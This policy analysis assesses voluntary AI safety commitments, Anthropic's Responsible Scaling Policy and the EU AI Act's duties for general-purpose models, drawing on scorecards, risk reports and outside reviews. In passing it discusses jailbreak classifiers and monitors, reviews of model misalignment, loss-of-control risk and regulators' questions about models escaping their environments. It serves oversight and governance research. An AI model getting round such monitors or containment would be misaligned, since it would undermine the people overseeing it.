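Weight security was the weakest area, with an average score of 17%. That average leaves out the three points, the maximum, that Palantir received by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Of the other companies, ten scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points each.

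Default points also inflate the top score. Half of the companies got full credit by default for marking audio and images, because they had no models that produced either. The other half still averaged about 84%. Leaving out the default points for both commitments would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

These scores measure disclosed activity. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish. A developer with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, and it might have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account could help a thief. A point is also weaker evidence than it looks. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected.

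The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. There are no earlier scores to compare them with, and the researchers' automated search covered activity from the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first company signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which would at least give evaluators a claim to check. The scores are even weaker evidence that the commitments reduced harm, because a company can earn all three points for red-teaming and then release the model whatever the testers find.

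### Frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul deadline made one promise easy to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitment by 10 February 2025. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), six companies got an F and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says the Midas Project's tracker showed that six companies fully complied, four partly complied and six fell short.

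Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks. METR evaluates AI models and had proposed such policies in 2023. The list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Magic and NVIDIA, but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. If partial compliance meant that a company had published something, the number of original signatories with a framework did not rise after the deadline.

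METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

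The broadest regular grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material, including news reports, and a voluntary company survey. The index therefore covers more than the Wang study and relies more on the reviewers' opinions.

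| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, four got a lower overall grade this time and only Meta got a higher one. The best grade in "existential safety", which concerns the control of very powerful systems, was D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

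### Would they have done it anyway?

All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this, so companies had a reason to do it without the commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. These scores are close to what we would expect if companies had mostly done what suited them and counted it as compliance.

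The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. Evaluators of voluntary pollution programmes face the same problem, because the firms that join tend to be cleaner already.

The Seoul commitments give better evidence of an effect. Companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, before any had promised to, but METR's original comparison in August 2024 covered only three. Six months later, the Midas Project's tracker gave ten signatories at least partial credit. The deadline probably explains some of that increase, though companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act. However, the increase is in an activity indicator, and none of the graders identifies a release that a company delayed, or a safeguard that it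 added, because of its Seoul commitments.

### What a broken promise costs

Mistral, a French developer, is the best test of the reputational theory. It signed the commitments in Seoul, but the Midas Project named it among the companies that fell short, and METR's list of December 2025 does not include it. In July 2026 it had the lowest score in the AI Safety Index. Four months later President Macron's government accepted its signature on a new safety declaration. Mistral signed in Seoul as a frontier developer, so it would be odd for it to argue that its models were not advanced enough to count as "frontier AI" under the Seoul definition.

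The governments that collected the promises did little to enforce them. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let a British institute test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given that access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the responsible ministry, when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit, but they were discussed offsite, in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

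The trackers found many breaches, but Wang and colleagues, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute do not trace a lost customer, investor or contract to a missed commitment. Had breaches been rare, the absence of punished companies could have meant that the threat of a penalty was deterring them. Companies might still be penalized in ways that are hard to see, for instance if a researcher quietly turns down a job. For now, the link between a broken promise and a penalty for the company is the least supported step in the theory.

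Weakening a pause pledge does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, because they let a company revise its approach, even by giving up a burdensome promise, if it gives its reasons. (The next section covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the best-known of these pledges.) The index that criticised the weakening of these pledges still ranked Anthropic first. It compares companies with each other, so a company that weakens its pledges loses little standing if its rivals do the same.

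### A template for law

The strongest defence of the commitments, which does not depend on reputation, is that they were a trial run. On this view, companies found out what a safety framework could contain, and legislators had something concrete to copy. The White House had asked for binding rules to come later, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul commitments, told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

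METR compares the company policies with California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for measurable risk tiers. Both resemble what the companies had agreed to in Seoul, which also required thresholds that people could check. The similar wording is consistent with Seoul having influenced these rules, but it does not show that Seoul was necessary, because lawmakers could have taken the idea straight from the policies that companies had published since 2023. Evidence from the drafting, such as a legislator's notes or an official's account of which text they worked from, would help settle this.

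A law modeled on voluntary commitments also inherits their weaknesses. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with outside advice, and SB 53 likewise requires developers to describe the thresholds they use. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing, which could weaken the pressure for a law. Nobody knows whether binding rules would have come sooner without the commitments. If legislators would otherwise have had nothing workable to enact, the commitments were a modest success, even if no company was ever penalized for breaking one.

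### The Paris Call

The declaration that Mistral signed in November 2026 is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a new promise of the same type. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as first-day signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

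Developers promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could fix part of what made the White House commitments so hard to check. But the promise to create a repository has no deadline, unlike the Seoul promise to publish frameworks, so an evaluator could not say when signatories had broken it.

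## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It is one of the few governance measures whose author has published a causal theory for it and then assessed the results. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version in February 2026, it listed four ways it had hoped the policy would reduce risk and assessed each one.

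Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and the outsiders who have checked it relied heavily on material the company gave them. Anthropic also published its theory of how the policy would work at the same time as the grades, two and a half years after the policy began, so it already knew how things had gone when it described what it had hoped for.

### Thresholds and safety levels

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. Each one tied a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone create a biological weapon, to a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what much stronger models would require. It also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so it would have to wait if a model became dangerous before they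 were ready.

ASL-3 covers the theft of model weights and misuse, mainly by people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the layers it planned against misuse. Access controls determine which customers can use a model with looser settings. Separate AI models called classifiers check each request and the answer as the model writes it. Slower monitors then look for anything the classifiers missed. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, staff patch it or adjust the model's instructions.

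| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original if-then commitments and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI-research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
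| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the unconditional promise to wait for safeguards |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds for AI research and novel weapons; more say for a company trust over outside review |

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of its own rules. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these breaches posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well do that, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it wrote for itself.

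### Pressure inside the company

Anthropic calls the first of its mechanisms an "internal forcing function". The idea is that staff will work harder to build certain safeguards if they know a model cannot launch without them. The company counts this as a success, saying that the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. It also says that it activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

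Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3, has explained how the pressure worked. Besides good research, making a model hard to jailbreak requires engineers to build the classifiers into the product, other staff to handle customers whose harmless requests get blocked, and companies that resell the model to run the same checks. Many of these people have other priorities. Because of the policy, they all knew that the company wanted this done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had a part in the many decisions that affected the work. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without something very like the policy.

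This is better evidence of an effect than anything from the White House or Seoul commitments, because someone who saw the decisions has described how the policy changed them. It is still one insider's judgement, and the many Anthropic employees who worry about biological weapons might have pushed for classifiers without the policy. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result justified the effort.

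The evidence on security is weaker. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limiting how much data can leave its network, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this focus may have displaced less glamorous work that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic settled the question in version 2.2 of the policy by excluding such employees from the threats ASL-3 must cover, in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Its claim that the standard proved feasible therefore applies to this narrower version.

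*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's second formal risk assessment, notes that when ASL-3 was fifteen months old, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The disclosure reflects well on the company's reporting, but it means that Anthropic had overestimated its protection for much of the time it was describing the classifiers as a success.

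In its February account, Anthropic does not name any model whose training or release it delayed. The evidence for internal pressure therefore concerns safeguards that the company could afford and finish in time.

### Imitation by rivals

Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its policy and governments might eventually turn it into law. It also counts this as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies introduced classifiers against biological misuse. Anthropic cites California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice as examples of government action.

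The timing is consistent with rivals following Anthropic's example, but they may have been responding to Karnofsky and METR, who were promoting the same idea in 2023. The classifiers are stronger evidence than the documents because they cost money to run and sometimes annoy customers. But Anthropic does not show that its policy led any rival to introduce one.

Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies and to improve their practice as a result. He now expects committed staff at a few companies to do good work under loosely worded policies, and rivals to feel pressure to match whatever work they can see. If he is right, counting published frameworks won't show whether good practice is spreading.

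Companies can also copy each other's retreats, and Anthropic was not the only developer to weaken its pause pledge.

### The biological threshold

Anthropic had expected capability thresholds to create agreement about risk. When a model reached one, the company would apply its own safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly did not happen, because it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

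Biology is its main example. The quickest and easiest tests check whether a model knows enough to help with dangerous work. If a model fails them, Anthropic can argue that the model would be of little use to an attacker. Its models now pass most of these tests, so the company can no longer make that argument with confidence. But passing does not show that the danger is high, because a person with correct instructions still has to carry them out in a laboratory, where a procedure can fail for many reasons that a written test doesn't cover.

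To learn more, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, which involves physical laboratory work. Karnofsky, describing the same effort, mentions a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to different conditions, such as working with or without a model, and compares how they do. Anthropic reports that its results remained ambiguous. Karnofsky says that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

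Part of the difficulty is that, according to Anthropic, such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. An alarming result would still apply to those models, but a reassuring one would cover only the older model, which customers may no longer use.

For statistical reasons, this problem is worse when the task is hard. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of untrained people could complete a laboratory procedure unaided and 10% could do it with a model's help. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A trial of ordinary size could therefore miss a model that doubles an amateur's chance of success.

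Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". It responded by taking precautions, because its own rule depended on whether it could show that a model was safe enough. A government considering costly restrictions usually wants evidence that the model is dangerous. The test results that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 were therefore too weak to persuade others. The company had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like.

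The fourth mechanism depended on this one. Anthropic expected that some later safeguards, such as protection against attackers backed by powerful states, would be beyond any single company, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. It concludes that government action has been slow and that safety has gained little traction at the US federal level. It blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, but it had assumed that concern would rise as models became more capable. There was little reason to expect officials to respond if Anthropic could not use the tests to show them that a threshold had been crossed.

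### What version 3 changed

Anthropic responded by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists both in a table for each threshold. For models that could help expert teams create novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Its more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

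The new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals with dates, and Anthropic grades itself on them. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to lower them just because it has failed to meet them. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. Both are activities, so completing them is little evidence that the models became safer.

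Another goal from the first Roadmap was more informative because it set a definite standard that Anthropic could have failed to meet. The company promised to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. However, Anthropic chose the standard, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

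The other large addition is Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. Each one describes how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve.

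Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

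In return, Anthropic gave up the general promise to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate. Its remaining commitment is to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every rival at that level is managing the risk well and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither condition is likely to apply often, because companies rarely know this much about each other's unreleased models and safeguards.

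### Whether a revisable promise tests anything

Karnofsky argues that the old promise was doing harm. Leaders at Anthropic thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. The safeguards for those thresholds would have needed to withstand state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to build them in time without stopping or drastically slowing development. The RAND Corporation, which Anthropic cites on this point, has said that the highest security level it defines for model weights is not currently possible.

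Karnofsky thinks an impossible requirement distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to pause, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure. A simple causal chain leaves out this kind of feedback loop, which Karnofsky saw up close.

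He also thinks Anthropic would achieve little by pausing on its own. Rivals would carry on, and the public might think Anthropic was raising a false alarm, since the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. He expects ambitious but achievable goals to accomplish more.

Critics in the AI safety community reply that a promise means little if the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. Some say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company, and that people made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression that it had committed to pause, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what. Critics also point out that he and the company's leaders stand to gain financially from its growth. Others object that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, when it could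 have campaigned much more loudly for a pause.

People also disagree about how the policy was originally meant to reduce harm. Karnofsky says he always expected such policies to work mainly by preparing the way for regulation, and never counted on companies pausing voluntarily. Another early defender of the policy agrees that the original rationale depended on regulation, but thinks it is much weaker now that strong regulation is unlikely, and sees version 3 as relying on transparency instead. METR's original proposal partly supports Karnofsky, because it suggested that companies might continue development if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided they said openly that doing so was no longer safe. But critics say that Anthropic's own text read as an unconditional promise, and that the company could have stated the condition plainly if it had meant one.

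The answer depends on what the promise is for. If it is meant to organise a company's staff around a goal, Anthropic can revise it occasionally without losing much, especially as Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for this revision. If it is meant to restrain the company when safety requires a large sacrifice, it had to hold in the situation Anthropic foresaw, and it did not. The record so far supports the claim that such a policy can get safeguards built when the sacrifice is manageable, but not the claim that it can make a company stop.

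### The threshold for accelerated research

A threshold that Anthropic had once linked to these higher safeguards became a practical concern within nine months. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

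In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity. The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If each contributes half, doubling the overall pace with no extra computing power requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement requires about nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's very rough estimate is ten times. On this reasoning, AI could make researchers several times more productive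 long before the company reached its threshold.

Outside review of Anthropic's claims about this risk began with the company's first Risk Report, from February 2026, which rated the risk very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR based its own view partly on its tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR then prepared its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to take account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, which would be a small but definite effect of outside review.

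The August 2026 report was more contentious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

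In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once a finding could no longer force a pause. The August wording counts against that prediction, although the gap between the two versions was small.

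METR published a broader assessment on the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Measurements this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the research threshold has the same weakness as the biological one, even though it looks more precise.

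Outsiders cannot examine the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. An earlier review covered another part of the August report, on models that might act against their developers' wishes, and its reviewers had less freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

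Anthropic warned in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for a planned sale of shares, that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in a second amendment that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before that announcement, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because, as Cotra reports, the definition in force since July covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

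The announcement could be a success for version 3, if the new policy made it easier for Anthropic to admit what it had found. But Anthropic may also have made the announcement because METR had published its assessment five days earlier, or because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits.

Karnofsky had feared that, under the old policy, a finding of this kind would require a pause or a drastic slowdown. Under version 3.0, it does not trigger an automatic halt, and most of the measures listed beside the threshold, such as security research and better monitoring of internal work, were already in the company's plans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow down alone. On 2 December, Anthropic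 (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy.

The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 if the original schedule still applies. Version 3.0 required outside review of any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. Anthropic has now said that the company has met the threshold but its newest released model has not, so whether the next report needs outside review may depend on what Anthropic decides about its unreleased models.

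## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, but under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority can check a developer's judgement and fine it for neglecting a risk. The Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Those duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

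### What the Commission assessed in 2021

The European Commission assessed its original proposal in April 2021, nineteen months before the launch of ChatGPT. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) lists six problems. Two are the dangers AI poses to people's safety and to their fundamental rights. The other four are authorities that lack the power to enforce existing law, businesses that do not know how that law applies to AI, public mistrust that slows the use of AI, and the prospect of conflicting national rules. The safety examples include a medical scanner that misdiagnoses patients unlike those in its training data and an industrial robot that injures a worker.

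The Commission stated a causal theory. It reasoned that because AI systems are often opaque and unpredictable, existing law does not fully cover their risks and inspectors struggle to prove violations. It expected specific requirements to address the gaps in the law and stronger authorities to address the difficulty of proving violations. It then compared five options.

| Option | Compliance and paperwork costs by 2025 | Cost of checking compliance |
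|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| 2. Separate rules for each sector | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. One law for high-risk uses | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. The same law, with voluntary codes for other uses | €100 million to €500 million, or up to €3 billion with volunteers | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4. One law for all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

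It chose option 3+. None of the five singles out general-purpose models.

The cost figures are based on a hypothetical average system that costs €170,000 to develop. Compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, which the Commission rounded to 4% to 5%. It applied that share to the €65 billion that investors might spend on AI in the EU in 2025, which gives about €3 billion. It also assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. This method is reasonable for a law about recruitment software, but it does not show what it would cost to supervise a frontier model, which already took tens of millions of euros to train when the Act passed.

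The Commission gave no figures for the benefits. On safety, it argued that options covering more systems would prevent more harm, and it scored the options with plus signs. It could easily have done a break-even analysis. Option 3 would cost roughly €200 million to €600 million a year. If each life is valued at €10 million and the option had no other benefit, it would have to prevent 20 to 60 deaths a year to break even. People could then have debated whether high-risk AI was likely to cause that many deaths. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft a positive *Opinion* at the second attempt.

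The Commission also proposed indicators for judging the law later. The main safety indicator was the number of serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, both in total and as a share of the systems in use. Few measures in this field have an outcome indicator like this one. Other indicators tracked investment, companies' use of AI and public trust. The enforcement indicator was the number of products recalled or withdrawn. A lower number counted as better, so a regulator could score well by never ordering a recall.

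### Duties added without an assessment

The Council and Parliament added the rules for general-purpose models later. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* calls them a substantial change from the Commission's proposal. Negotiators were still exchanging drafts of the definition in the week of the final deal, in December 2023. The 2021 assessment therefore does not cover these duties or the companies that bear them, and no official study before the vote appears to have estimated what the duties would cost or prevent.

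In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) presented outside studies on how to recognise a highly capable model, what safety benchmarks can contribute, and whether a model's reach should count towards systemic risk. These studies can help officials decide which models to supervise and how to test them. They came more than a year after the law took effect, too late to help legislators decide which duties to impose.

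The negotiators had good reason to hurry, because a law that ignored general-purpose models would have been out of date when it passed. But they could have written even three pages on how the duties were supposed to make models safer without delaying the law, and later evaluators would have had something to test.

### The theory behind Article 55

Without those pages, an evaluator has to infer the theory from the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons) and from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

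Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test those models, including by red-teaming them, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The European Commission says these duties contribute to "safe and trustworthy innovation".

The Code's safety and security chapter turns the duties into a procedure. A developer writes a framework, which must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines measurable tiers for each risk, tests the model and compares the results with the tiers. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It normally gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The procedure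 closely resembles the if-then commitments companies made in Seoul, except that the company now has to show its reasoning to an authority.

| Step | Basis | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests for dangerous abilities | Article 55; the recitals call for tests before release in particular | Stated |
| The developer reduces the risks it finds | Article 55; the Code makes acceptable risk a condition for going ahead | The duty is stated; that safeguards will work is inferred |
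| A written framework improves the decision | The Code requires a framework | Inferred |
| The AI Office notices weak tests or safeguards | The Act lets it demand documents and examine models | The powers are stated; the skill to use them is inferred |
| The threat of penalties makes the developer improve | The Act calls for "dissuasive" fines | Stated as an aim |
| Safer models lead to less harm | The Act aims at a high level of protection for health and safety | The aim is stated; the link is inferred |

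The theory is most explicit about what companies and officials must do, and least developed on how the required documents would change a company's decisions. Developers choose their own risk tiers, as they did under the Seoul commitments, so a company could set lenient ones and release the model it already planned to release. The least supported step is the assumption that the AI Office would notice and could make the company reconsider.

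Fines may deter companies less than their size suggests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If, to use invented figures, the company saw a 20% chance that the Commission would catch a violation and expected a fine of a third of the maximum if caught, the expected cost would be €80 million, less than one day's sales. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, which is probably the stronger threat to a company with many European customers.

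### The compute threshold and the signatories

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, and each token, or word fragment, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

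6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would need 1.08 × 10^25 and fall just over.

A model just above the training-compute threshold is probably not much more dangerous than one just below it, but a developer can calculate whether its model will cross the threshold before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, though a developer can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and it can amend the threshold. These provisions make the rules less dependent on computing power as a measure of danger, but they rely on officials noticing the exceptions.

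Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while others must demonstrate compliance another way. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and the list included no Chinese developers.

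Comparing signatories with non-signatories would be a poor test of the Code, because Article 55 binds both groups and companies chose which group to join. The AI Safety Index graded Mistral, which signed, below Meta, which refused, but Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that outsiders have never seen. The Code requires companies to publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. Because the AI Office holds much of the evidence, public grades are of limited use for judging the EU's rules.

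### Four months of enforcement

Officials can now compel developers to answer questions. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must provide that access and how the Commission conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the regulation on its AI Act website.

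The AI Office is short of people for this work. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If ten developers had models above the threshold, the office would have four specialists for each, while the companies have far larger technical teams. In 2021, though, the Commission had expected the whole law to need only about ten full-time staff at EU level. Officials can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced in June.

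The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

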